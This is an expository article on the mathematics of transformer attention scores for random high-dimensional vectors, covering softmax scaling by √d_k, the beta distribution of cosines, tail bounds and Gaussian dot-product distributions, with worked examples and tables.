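# How attention scores concentrate for high-dimensional Gaussian and spherical inputs

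## Attention scores, softmax and random vectors

A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, uses attention to combine information from different positions in its input. It stores a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). To update the vector at one position, an attention layer compares a vector for that position with vectors for the others, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the information at all the positions. Each comparison is an inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries.

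Two random directions in a plane can meet at any angle, but in several hundred dimensions they almost always meet at close to 90 degrees, so the inner product of two random vectors is usually small compared with the product of their lengths. This is an example of concentration, the tendency of a quantity that depends on many independent coordinates to stay close to its mean. A transformer begins training with random weights, so the geometry of random vectors affects whether its attention layers initially average almost evenly over all positions or put nearly all the weight on one or two. The outcome also depends on the factor that multiplies the inner products, so a claim that attention scores "vanish" in high dimension means little unless it specifies that factor.

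### One row of attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, described attention in terms of queries, keys and values. The query is the vector for the position under update. Every position that the layer may draw on has a key, for comparison with the query, and a value, which holds the content that goes into the average. Write d_k for the number of entries in a query or key, and n for the number of keys. The attention score of the j-th key is its inner product with the query times a scaling factor, which in the 2017 design is 1/√d_k:

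s_j = (q · k_j) / √d_k

Softmax then converts the n scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

With d_k = 4, the query (1, 0, 2, 1) has inner products 4, 2 and 0 with the keys (2, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, −1). Dividing by √4 = 2 gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the layer's output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.755, 0.335).

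A layer does this for many queries at once and stores the weights in a table with one row per query, so the weights for a single query are often called a "row" of attention. In models that generate text, the number of keys n changes from row to row. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that the token at position i can attend only to positions 1 to i, because during training later tokens would reveal what the model is learning to predict. Row i therefore has n = i keys.

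Now add 10 to every score in the example, so that the row reads 12, 11, 10. Each exponential grows by the same factor e¹⁰, the factor appears both above and below the fraction line, and it cancels. The weights stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Programmers rely on this. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics of attention, gives the usual recipe of subtracting the largest score from the whole row before exponentiating, which avoids numerical overflow and leaves the result unchanged. Dividing one weight by another shows what does matter:

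w_i / w_j = exp(s_i − s_j)

The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Neighbouring scores in the example differ by 1, so neighbouring weights differ by a factor of e, about 2.72. If every score in a row is 50, the weights are uniform, just as they are if every score is 0.

Multiplying the scores is another matter, because it stretches the differences:

| Scores | Attention weights |
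|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 (no division by √d_k) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 |

The order of the keys is the same in all four rows, but the first row is close to a plain average and the last is close to copying a single value. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, follow statistical physics in calling the multiplier an inverse temperature, β. If a key's score falls a further δ behind the best score in the row, its weight relative to the best key is multiplied by e^(−βδ).

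Self-attention multiplies a token vector x with d entries by learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get that token's query, key and value. The queries and keys have dimension d_k, which usually differs from d. The original transformer had d = 512 and ran eight parallel attention operations, or heads, per layer, each with d_k = 64, so it divided the scores by √64 = 8. The random initial values of W_Q and W_K have their own effects, but treating the query and keys directly as random vectors is enough to show the basic behaviour.

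### Two models of a random vector

The theory mostly uses two kinds of random vector. A standard Gaussian vector has d entries, each drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). A random unit vector has length 1 and a direction uniform on the sphere, so its chance of landing in any patch of the sphere is proportional to the patch's area.

Dividing a standard Gaussian vector g by its length ‖g‖ gives a vector uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) explains why. The Gaussian density (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖g‖²/2) depends only on the length of g, so rotations don't change the distribution of g. They therefore don't change the distribution of g/‖g‖ either, and the uniform distribution is the only one on the sphere with this property. Dividing by the length makes the entries dependent, because their squares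 must add up to 1. If the first entry is large, the squares of the others must have a smaller sum.

How much the two models differ depends on how much ‖g‖ varies. The squared length is the sum g₁² + … + g_d². Each term has mean 1, because g_i has variance 1, so the sum has mean d. The fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3, so g_i² has variance 3 − 1² = 2. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the squared length has variance 2d and standard deviation √(2d).

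The length ‖g‖ fluctuates much less than ‖g‖². If ‖g‖² = d + ε, then ‖g‖ is approximately √d + ε/(2√d). Since ε has typical size √(2d), the second term has typical size 1/√2, or about 0.7, in any dimension. At d = 768, the token width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the squared length is 768 ± 39 and the length is 27.7 ± 0.7, a variation of 2.6%. At d_k = 64, the length is 8 ± 0.7, a variation of nearly 9%, so treating the length as √d_k is noticeably less accurate inside a single head.

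Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves the square-root step for every dimension. The mean length differs from √d by at most 1/√d, and the variance of the length is at most 2. In the notes' simulations, which used 100 random points for each d, the average length was 10.10 for d = 100, 31.61 for d = 1,000 and 1000.03 for d = 1,000,000, while the variance of the length stayed between 0.33 and 0.54 throughout.

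This can look wrong at first, since the Gaussian density is highest at the origin. But there is almost no volume near the origin of a high-dimensional space. The volume available at a given distance grows so fast with the distance that it outweighs the falling density until about √d, where the two effects balance, and the bulk of the probability sits in a thin shell there. Nor does the shell depend on the normal distribution. Vershynin proves the same concentration for any vector with independent entries of mean square 1 and sufficiently light tails. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025) goes further and drops independence. It bounds the variance of the length by a universal constant for every isotropic log-concave vector, which covers, after rescaling, a point chosen uniformly from any convex body. (Isotropic means that the vector spreads equally in all directions, with variance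 1 in each; log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function.)

So a Gaussian vector is, to within a few percent, √d times a random unit vector. Conversely, if we multiply a random unit vector by √d, the joint distribution of any fixed number of its entries approaches that of independent N(0,1) variables as d grows. *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector on the Sphere* (2025) calls this classical fact the Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel lemma.

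### Three conventions for the size of a score

Let t be the cosine of two vectors, their inner product after scaling each to length 1. For random unit vectors t has mean 0 by symmetry. Its typical size follows from rotating the space until one of the vectors points along the first axis, so that t is simply the first entry of the other. The d squared entries of that vector add up to 1 and all have the same mean, which must be 1/d. The standard deviation of t is therefore 1/√d, about 0.036 at d = 768. (The exact distribution of t is a rescaled beta distribution.)

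The raw inner product of two independent Gaussian vectors is the sum of d products g_i h_i, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has variance d and standard deviation √d. In Wegner's simulations, its variance rose from 9.83 at d = 10 to 1,022.83 at d = 1,000 and 101,435.71 at d = 100,000. Dividing the inner product by √d brings the variance back to 1.

In these cases, a score can be written as κt, where t is the cosine between the query and the key, and the scale factor κ multiplies it before softmax. The score spread τ is the standard deviation of one query's scores across random keys. For random unit vectors of dimension d, τ = κ/√d. Inside an attention head, the dimension is d_k, so τ = κ/√d_k.

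| Score | κ | τ | τ at d = 64 | τ at d = 768 | τ at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 1/√d | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Raw Gaussian inner product | about d | √d | 8 | 27.7 | 64 |
| Gaussian inner product divided by √d | about √d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As d grows, the typical size of a random key's attention score shrinks to zero for cosines, grows for raw Gaussian inner products, and stays the same for the standard transformer score, which divides the inner product by √d. Under all three conventions, a random key's score is about 1/√d of the score of a key pointing exactly along the query. At d = 768, the two scores are 0.036 and 1 for cosines, 27.7 and 768 for raw inner products, and 1 and 27.7 for the standard transformer score.

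The table says "about" because the length of the query varies. For a given query q and random Gaussian keys, the raw inner products have standard deviation exactly ‖q‖, so τ is ‖q‖/√d_k after the division. Because ‖q‖ concentrates near √d_k, different rows of the attention table have nearly the same spread, to within about 9% at d_k = 64. Without this concentration, some queries would produce sharp rows and others flat ones only because of their length.

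### Why the transformer divides by √d_k

In 2017 the two common ways to score a key were additive attention, which feeds the query and key through a small neural network, and dot-product attention, which takes their inner product and is much faster on standard hardware. Vaswani and colleagues noted that the two performed alike for small d_k, but that additive attention did better for large d_k when the inner products were not scaled. They suspected that large inner products push softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small. In a footnote, they calculated the variance of the inner product for independent components with mean 0 and variance 1. They credited Noam Shazeer with proposing the scaling.

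The derivative of an attention weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which approaches zero as w approaches 0 or 1. In the three-key example, the leading weight is 0.665 and the derivative is 0.22. When the scores are 8, 4 and 0, the leading weight is 0.982 and the derivative drops to 0.018, so training has a much smaller gradient to follow. At d_k = 1,024, the raw inner products of Gaussian vectors have a standard deviation of 32, and a gap of 32 between two scores makes the ratio of their weights nearly 10¹⁴.

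For the performance gap itself, the 2017 paper relied on Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, who trained recurrent networks, the transformer's predecessors, to translate English into German. They varied the attention dimension and ran each configuration four times. The results, in BLEU (a measure of overlap with human reference translations, higher being better), were these:

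| Attention dimension | Unscaled dot-product | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.03 | 22.23 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 21.78 | 22.47 |
| 1,024 | 18.22 | 22.10 |

The collapse at 1,024 is far larger than the variation between runs. Britz and colleagues wrote that the dimension had "little effect", but that describes only the additive column. The results support the conjecture but don't establish it, because nobody measured softmax gradients in that experiment. Also, if the components had unit variance, the spread would already be 11 at dimension 128, where dot-product attention did fine. The components in those networks presumably had a smaller variance than the footnote assumes.

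Later texts tend to present the mechanism as settled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for instance, explains that large inner products can make softmax weights nearly one-hot early in training and leave the gradients poorly scaled.

Dividing by √d_k removes the scores' dependence on dimension, but not on the scale of the queries and keys. If the components of queries and keys have standard deviations σ_Q and σ_K, the scaled score has variance of about σ_Q²σ_K², as *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) points out, so τ ≈ σ_Qσ_K. The same paper shows attention maps for ten positions, all computed with the division by √d_k, with σ_Q = σ_K set to 0.006, 1, 4 and 8. By the formula, τ runs from 0.00004 to 64 across these maps, and the weights go from nearly uniform to sharply peaked.

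Some designs therefore fix the lengths. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) rescales every query and key to length √d_k, divides the inner product by √d_k, and multiplies by a learnable gain that starts at 1 for each head. κ is then exactly the gain times √d_k, and training can raise or lower it.

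## The inner product of two random unit vectors

The cosine t between two random unit vectors has standard deviation 1/√d, which gives its typical size. But softmax exponentiates its scores, so a few unusually large cosines can matter more than all the typical ones. Calculating how often they occur requires the full distribution of t, which has an exact formula in every dimension. The formula has two short derivations, and each makes different consequences easy to see.

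### Fixing one of the vectors

Let u and v be independent random unit vectors with d entries, and let t be their inner product. As in the calculation of the standard deviation, we can rotate the space so that v becomes e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). Then t is the first entry of the rotated u, which is still uniform on the sphere, so t has the same distribution as one entry of a random unit vector. *Incompatibility probability of random quantum measurements* (2019) makes the same reduction more formally. It writes the two vectors as Ue₁ and Ve₁ for random rotations U and V, and combines the rotations into one, W, which is also uniformly random. The inner product is then the first entry of We₁.

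The argument doesn't require v to be random, so a fixed query has the same distribution of cosines with random keys as a random query does, as long as the keys are independent of the query. *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (Iscen, Furon and colleagues, 2014) states the result for a fixed vector m of any length, whose inner product with a random unit vector is ‖m‖ times t.

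It also follows that the cosines of one query with n independent random keys are independent of each other, which makes a row of attention scores easy to analyse. Among three random vectors u, v and w, any two of the pairwise cosines are independent, but all three together are not. For example, if u is almost parallel to both v and w, then v and w must be almost parallel too.

### Slicing the sphere

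To find the distribution of the first entry, cut the sphere with two planes perpendicular to the first axis, at heights t and t + dt. The chance that the entry falls between t and t + dt is the share of the sphere's surface that lies between the planes. In three dimensions this piece is a thin ring of radius √(1−t²). In d dimensions it is a thin belt around a lower-dimensional sphere of the same radius, and the size of that sphere grows as the radius to the power d − 2. The belt is also slanted, so its width is dt/√(1−t²) and not dt. Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, multiply the two factors:

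(1−t²)^((d−2)/2) × (1−t²)^(−1/2) = (1−t²)^((d−3)/2)

Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the density of t for −1 ≤ t ≤ 1:

f(t) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) × (1−t²)^((d−3)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers and equals (m−1)! at a positive integer m. The constant in front is close to √(d/2π) when d is large. At d = 768 it is about 11, so the density has a tall, narrow peak at zero.

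苏剑林 (2019), in *The Angle Distribution of Two Random Vectors in n-dimensional Space*, works with the angle θ between the vectors instead. In spherical coordinates its density is proportional to sin^(d−2) θ, and substituting t = cos θ removes one power of the sine and gives f(t) again. The angular form shows directly why high-dimensional vectors tend to be perpendicular. At d = 768 the exponent is 766, so although the sine of 80° is 0.985, the density at 80° is only about 8 millionths of the density at 90°.

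The density has a standard name after a change of scale. Let y = (1+t)/2, which moves the range from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Then 1 − t² = 4y(1−y), and the density of y is proportional to [y(1−y)]^((d−3)/2). A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), has density proportional to y^(a−1)(1−y)^(b−1) on [0, 1]. Matching the exponents gives

(1+t)/2 ~ Beta((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2)

To simulate the cosine between two random unit vectors at d = 768, a program can draw y from Beta(383.5, 383.5) and return 2y − 1 instead of generating both vectors.

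### What the formula gives in low dimensions

The exponent (d−3)/2 changes sign at d = 3, so the shape of the distribution changes a great deal over the first few dimensions.

| d | Density of t | Shape | Share of pairs with \|t\| above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(π√(1−t²)) | piles up at −1 and 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1/2 | flat | 0.500 |
| 4 | (2/π)√(1−t²) | semicircle | 0.391 |
| 10 | proportional to (1−t²)^3.5 | bell | 0.117 |
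| 64 | proportional to (1−t²)^30.5 | narrow bell | 0.00002 |

In the plane, every angle is equally likely, and the cosine changes slowly near 0° and 180°, so a wide range of angles gives cosines close to ±1. In three dimensions, the ring of points with a given cosine has a smaller radius near the poles, which exactly cancels the effect of its greater slant. Slices of equal height therefore have equal area, as Archimedes showed, and the cosine is uniform. From four dimensions on, the shrinking radius has a larger effect than the slant, and the density peaks at zero.

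苏剑林 points out that angles look fairly evenly spread in the two- and three-dimensional spaces people can picture, which helps explain why the high-dimensional result feels wrong. The variances in that article give the angle a standard deviation of 39° for d = 3, 19° for d = 10, 5.8° for d = 100 and 1.8° for d = 1,000. As d grows, the variance approaches 1/(d−2) in squared radians, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.1° at d = 768.

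### A ratio of gamma variables

The second derivation starts from Gaussian vectors. Draw a standard Gaussian vector g and divide it by its length to get a random unit vector, whose first entry is t = g₁/‖g‖. Squaring gives

t² = X / (X + Y), where X = g₁²/2 and Y = (g₂² + … + g_d²)/2

X and Y are independent gamma variables. A gamma variable of shape a has density proportional to x^(a−1) e^(−x) for positive x. A change of variables in the normal density shows that half the square of a standard normal variable is a gamma variable of shape 1/2. The sum of independent gamma variables is also a gamma variable, and its shape is the sum of their shapes. So X has shape 1/2 and Y, a sum of d − 1 independent gamma variables of shape 1/2, has shape (d−1)/2.

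It remains to find the distribution of X/(X+Y). For general shapes a and b, the joint density of X and Y is proportional to x^(a−1) y^(b−1) e^(−(x+y)). Rewrite it in terms of the total s = x + y and the share r = x/s. Then x = rs, y = (1−r)s, and the area element dx dy becomes s dr ds. The density turns into

r^(a−1) (1−r)^(b−1) × s^(a+b−1) e^(−s)

One factor contains only r and the other only s, so the share and the total are independent, and the share follows Beta(a, b). With a = 1/2 and b = (d−1)/2,

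t² ~ Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2)

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) recovers the density of t from the distribution of t². Since t and −t have the same distribution, P(t > x) is half of P(t² > x²) for positive x, and differentiating gives the same formula as slicing the sphere.

Unlike the slicing argument, this calculation shows that the length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its cosine with a fixed direction, because the total is ‖g‖²/2 and is independent of the share.

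Likewise, the sum of the squares of any k entries of a random real unit vector in d dimensions follows Beta(k/2, (d−k)/2). A complex entry has a real and an imaginary part, so it counts as two real entries. *Exploiting Low-Rank Objective Structure in Discrete Quadratic Optimization* (2026) derives Beta(1, r−1) for the squared magnitude of one entry of a random complex unit vector with r entries. *Exact probability laws of random inner products* (2026) derives Beta(2, d−2) for the squared length of such a vector's projection onto a two-dimensional complex subspace of C^d. A beta distribution whose first shape parameter is 1 has an especially simple tail, which leads to a short proof of a tail bound below.

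### Moments and the normal limit

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a+b), so the mean of t² is 1/d, which agrees with the standard deviation of 1/√d found earlier. The variance of Beta(a, b) is ab/((a+b)²(a+b+1)), which here comes to 2(d−1)/(d²(d+2)). Adding the square of the mean gives the fourth moment of t:

E[t⁴] = 2(d−1)/(d²(d+2)) + 1/d² = 3/(d(d+2))

A normal variable with the same variance would have fourth moment 3/d². The cosine's fourth moment is d/(d+2) times that, or 0.97 times at d = 64 and 0.997 times at d = 768. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, large values are slightly rarer than a normal distribution would suggest.

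The density also shows the Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel limit, because x = √d·t has density proportional to (1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2), which tends to exp(−x²/2) as d grows. The normal approximation is good near zero and worse in the tails. At d = 64, a cosine of 0.5 is four standard deviations from zero. The normal approximation gives a probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ that the cosine exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, but the exact probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Iscen and colleagues use a corrected version that replaces √d·t with √(d−1) · 2t/(1+√(1−t²)). It gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ here, which is close to the exact value, and takes very little extra computation.

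The moments can also be used to test whether a set of vectors points in uniformly random directions. Das and Chaudhari studied a method of training image models that includes a penalty, SIGReg, meant to make the model's output vectors look like Gaussian samples. For 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs has an expected value of 1/64 ≈ 0.0156 and, by their formula, a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the 256 vectors all lie in a 48-dimensional subspace, the average is at least 0.0170, which is more than ten standard deviations above the expected value.

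They then searched for sets of 256 vectors, confined to 48 of the 64 dimensions, that satisfied SIGReg as well as possible. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every set as Gaussian, but a penalty that compares the sorted cosines with the quantiles of the beta law rejected them all. The comparison is also strict in principle, because a distribution on the sphere must be uniform if the cosine of two independent draws from it follows the beta law exactly. The vectors that trained networks produce usually fail this test because of how embeddings are structured.

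### How rare large cosines are

The exact tail probability is an integral of the beta density, and statistical software computes it directly. Write I_x(a, b) for the probability that a Beta(a, b) variable is at most x, a function known as the regularised incomplete beta function. From the distribution of t², Iscen and colleagues obtain

P(|t| ≥ ε) = 1 − I_(ε²)(1/2, (d−1)/2)

*Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on adding noise to data for privacy, uses the symmetric beta law instead and writes P(t ≤ x) as I_((1+x)/2)((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2). The two formulas agree. At d = 64, the dimension of each attention head in the original transformer, they give a probability of 0.43 that the cosine falls outside ±0.1. At d = 768 the probability is 0.0055, about 1 in 180.

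For proofs, a simple upper bound is more useful than a special function. The usual one is

P(t ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−dε²/2)

and the beta law gives it quickly for d ≥ 3. Let t₂ be the second entry of the same random unit vector. The sum t² + t₂² follows Beta(1, (d−2)/2), and the chance that it exceeds x is exactly (1−x)^((d−2)/2). Since t² can't be larger than t² + t₂²,

P(|t| ≥ ε) ≤ (1−ε²)^((d−2)/2)

By symmetry, P(t ≥ ε) is at most half of this. The logarithm of the ratio of that half to exp(−dε²/2) is largest at ε² = 2/d, where it equals 1 − ln 2 + (d/2 − 1) ln(1 − 2/d). This maximum is −0.24 at d = 3 and falls towards −0.69 as d grows. The logarithm is therefore always negative, so P(t ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−dε²/2).

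*A probabilistic view of latent space graphs and phase transitions* (Liu and Rácz, 2021) proves a weaker bound, 2 exp(−dε²/4), for ε ≥ 1/√d. The table compares all these bounds with the exact two-sided probability at d = 768.

| Probability that \|t\| exceeds ε, d = 768 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0055 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Normal approximation | 0.0056 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| (1−ε²)^((d−2)/2) | 0.021 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
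| 2 exp(−dε²/2) | 0.043 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 exp(−dε²/4), from Liu and Rácz | 0.29 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The standard bound is about eight times too large at ε = 0.1 and about twenty times too large at ε = 0.2. This error is usually harmless because the bound's exponent is correct to leading order, and the exponent determines how many vectors a set can hold before large cosines appear. The exponent in Liu and Rácz's bound is half as large, so its error grows quickly with ε. They lose the factor of two in the final step of their proof, where they replace (d−1)/d with 1/2 so that one formula covers every dimension d ≥ 2. Before that step, their bound is 0.0061 at ε = 0.1, only 11% above the exact value.

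### The mean of exp(κt)

Softmax divides each exponentiated score by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention*, call this sum the normalising constant and treat approximating it in limited memory as a separate problem. If the score is κt, where κ is the scale factor, and the n keys are random, the expected value of the sum is nM(κ), where M(κ) is the mean of exp(κt).

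The even moments of t follow from the beta distribution of t², and the odd ones are zero by symmetry:

E[t^(2k)] = 1·3·5···(2k−1) / (d(d+2)···(d+2k−2))

Expanding exp(κt) as a power series and averaging each term gives

M(κ) = Σ κ^(2k) / (2^k k! · d(d+2)···(d+2k−2)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the series of a modified Bessel function of the first kind, I_ν, a standard function that appears in many problems with circular or spherical symmetry. (It has no connection with the incomplete beta function, which also goes by the letter I.) In that notation,

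M(κ) = Γ(d/2) (2/κ)^(d/2−1) I_(d/2−1)(κ)

The series also shows how the mean compares with the normal approximation. If t were exactly normal with variance 1/d, the mean of exp(κt) would be exp(κ²/2d), whose series has d^k where M(κ) has d(d+2)···(d+2k−2). Each denominator in M(κ) is at least as large, so M(κ) ≤ exp(κ²/2d) for every κ. The first correction is

ln M(κ) ≈ κ²/(2d) − κ⁴/(4d²(d+2))

The second term is small compared with the first when κ is small against d. That makes the exponent accurate. For M(κ) itself to be accurate to within a few percent, the second term must be small compared with 1, which requires κ to be well below d^(3/4). The values at d = 64 show the difference:

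| κ at d = 64 | M(κ) | exp(κ²/2d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cosine) | 1.0078 | 1.0078 |
| 8 (√d, standard attention) | 1.643 | 1.649 |
| 16 (2√d) | 6.98 | 7.39 |
| 64 (d, unscaled Gaussian vectors) | about 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹³ |

With the standard scaling, the average random key thus contributes about 1.65 to the denominator, almost regardless of dimension. A key pointing exactly along the query would contribute exp(√d), which is 2,981 at d = 64 and about 10¹² at d = 768. Chen and colleagues allow any keys and queries of length up to r, so their r² is the largest possible κ. Because they assume no randomness, they have to allow for keys that line up with the query, which is why the memory requirements they find grow roughly as exp(r²) over part of the range they study.

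M(κ) is also the normalising constant of the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the best-known non-uniform distribution on the sphere, which favours directions near a chosen unit vector μ. Its density relative to the uniform distribution is exp(κ μ·x)/M(κ), and statisticians call κ the concentration parameter. The distribution arises when a Gaussian vector with mean κμ and variance 1 in each entry is conditioned to have length 1. Softmax gives each uniformly random key a weight proportional to exp(κt), so the weighted distribution of keys approaches a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the query as the number of keys grows.

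The average cosine under the new distribution is the derivative of ln M(κ), which is about κ/d for κ well below d. At d = 768 and κ = √768 ≈ 27.7, the average is only 0.036, one standard deviation of the original distribution. In three dimensions, the same κ would produce a tight cluster around μ. The average cosine reaches 0.62 only when κ = d.

The bound on M(κ) gives a second proof of the tail bound. For any positive κ, Markov's inequality gives P(t ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−κε) M(κ) ≤ exp(−κε + κ²/(2d)). Choosing κ = dε minimizes the last expression and gives exp(−dε²/2) again.

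### Most pairs and all pairs

At d = 768, 99.4% of random pairs have a cosine within ±0.1, but a large collection of random vectors still contains many pairs outside that range, because the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of vectors. Twenty vectors form 190 pairs, and about 0.55% of random pairs fall outside ±0.1, so a set of twenty contains about one such pair on average. A thousand vectors form 499,500 pairs, of which about 2,750 are expected to fall outside ±0.1. At a threshold of ±0.2, the expected number of pairs outside the range reaches 1 at about 10,000 vectors.

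The union bound limits the chance that any pair among n vectors has an inner product larger than ε in absolute value. That chance is at most the sum of the chances for the separate pairs. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, each with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2), so the sum is below n² exp(−dε²/2), which is less than 1 when n is smaller than exp(dε²/4). At d = 768, that limit is about 7 vectors for ε = 0.1, 2,200 for ε = 0.2 and 32 million for ε = 0.3. The number of nearly orthogonal random vectors grows exponentially with dimension, but the rate depends on ε², so for a strict tolerance the limit can be small even in hundreds of dimensions.

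*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses a result of this type to show that random training data satisfy the near-orthogonality its theorems assume. For at most d^k vectors, with k fixed, every pairwise cosine is at most ln(d)/√d in absolute value with probability at least 1 − d^(2k+1−ln(d)/4). This bound tends to 1 as d grows, but for k = 1 it is positive only when ln d exceeds 12, or d is above about 160,000, because it relies on a loose tail estimate. Using the bound exp(−dε²/2) on each tail instead shows that 768 random vectors in 768 dimensions have all pairwise cosines below ln(768)/√768 = 0.24 in absolute value, with probability above 0.9998.

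Comparing one query with n keys gives n cosines, far fewer than the roughly n²/2 among all pairs in a set of n vectors. The query's largest cosine is therefore smaller than the largest in the whole set, and this smaller maximum determines how close a relevant key must be to stand out.

Vectors cannot all be orthogonal once they outnumber the dimensions. The inequality that Das and Chaudhari use for 48-dimensional subspaces also applies to the full space, so n unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of at least (n/d − 1)/(n − 1). For 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.0358, compared with 0.0361 for random directions. Choosing the vectors carefully can remove the least orthogonal pairs, but it can hardly reduce the typical cosine.

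Small cosines can also add up. To speed up image search, Iscen and colleagues store n unit vectors as a single sum and compare each query with that sum. If the query matches one stored vector exactly, that vector contributes 1 to the score. The other n − 1 vectors contribute random cosines whose total has a standard deviation of √((n−1)/d). In 768 dimensions, this noise is about 0.1 with 8 stored vectors, so the match is easy to detect. With 769 vectors the noise is 1, as large as the match's contribution, even though nearly all the individual cosines are below 0.1.

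## Gaussian inputs and quadratic forms

The beta law covers only directions. Gaussian queries and keys also vary in length, which makes the tails of the scores slightly heavier. A real attention layer places a weight matrix between two token vectors when it takes their inner product. This matrix has a larger effect than the random lengths because it determines whether the scores over random pairs approach a normal distribution as d grows.

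### The Gaussian dot product

Let x and y be independent standard Gaussian vectors with d entries, so that x·y has mean 0 and variance d. The rest of the distribution follows from its moment generating function, which is the average of exp(s x·y) as a function of s. Take one pair of entries and hold x₁ fixed. Then s x₁y₁ is normal with variance s²x₁², so the average over y₁ is exp(s²x₁²/2). Averaging this over x₁ gives (1−s²)^(−1/2) when |s| < 1, and infinity otherwise. The d pairs are independent, so their averages multiply:

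E exp(s x·y) = (1−s²)^(−d/2), for |s| < 1

Standard attention uses s = 1/√d. At d = 64 the average random key then contributes 1.655 to the softmax denominator, compared with 1.649 if the scores were exactly normal and 1.643 if all vectors had length exactly √d, so the three models nearly agree. Without the division by √d, s equals 1 and the average contribution is infinite in every dimension, whereas it was about 3 × 10¹⁰ for vectors of fixed length 8. Rare, very long queries cause the difference. For a query x, the exponentiated score averages exp(‖x‖²/2) over random keys, which exactly cancels the exponential decay of the Gaussian density. Every actual row has a finite denominator, but an average over many unscaled rows depends almost entirely on the few most extreme ones.

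Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal*, collects the exact formulas. One of them comes from the identity

x·y = (‖x+y‖² − ‖x−y‖²)/4

The vectors x + y and x − y are independent, and each entry has variance 2. So x·y is half the difference of two independent chi-square variables with d degrees of freedom (a chi-square variable is a sum of d squared standard normals). In two dimensions, x·y has the Laplace distribution, with density e^(−|z|)/2. In d dimensions, the density contains a Bessel function, and far from zero it falls off like |z|^(d/2−1) e^(−|z|). The far tail is therefore exponential in every dimension, although the centre looks more and more normal as d grows.

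To compare this with the sphere, we can write x·y = ‖x‖ ‖y‖ t, a product of three independent factors. The product ‖y‖t is the component of y in the direction of x, which is exactly N(0,1). Kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, measures tail weight and is 3 for any normal variable. The cosine t has kurtosis 3d/(d+2). Since E‖y‖² = d and E‖y‖⁴ = d(d+2), multiplying by an independent Gaussian length multiplies the kurtosis by (d+2)/d. The kurtosis is therefore 3 for ‖y‖t and 3 + 6/d for x·y.

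| | Random lengths | Kurtosis | At d = 64 | Chance of a value beyond ±4 standard deviations, d = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unit vectors | none | 3 − 6/(d+2) | 2.909 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One fixed query, Gaussian keys | keys | 3 | 3 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All pairs of Gaussian vectors | both | 3 + 6/d | 3.094 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Liu and Rácz make the same comparison with tail bounds. For Gaussian vectors, their bound on P(x·y ≥ u) is exp(−u²/(4d)) up to u = √2·d and exp(−u/(2√2)) beyond that. They point out that the exponential tail can't be improved to a Gaussian one, because the moment generating function E[exp(s x·y)] is infinite for s above 1. On the sphere, the tail is Gaussian for all u.

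For attention, the middle row of the table matters most, because softmax compares the scores of one query, which are exactly normal. The extra kurtosis over all pairs comes entirely from mixing queries whose score spreads ‖x‖ differ slightly.

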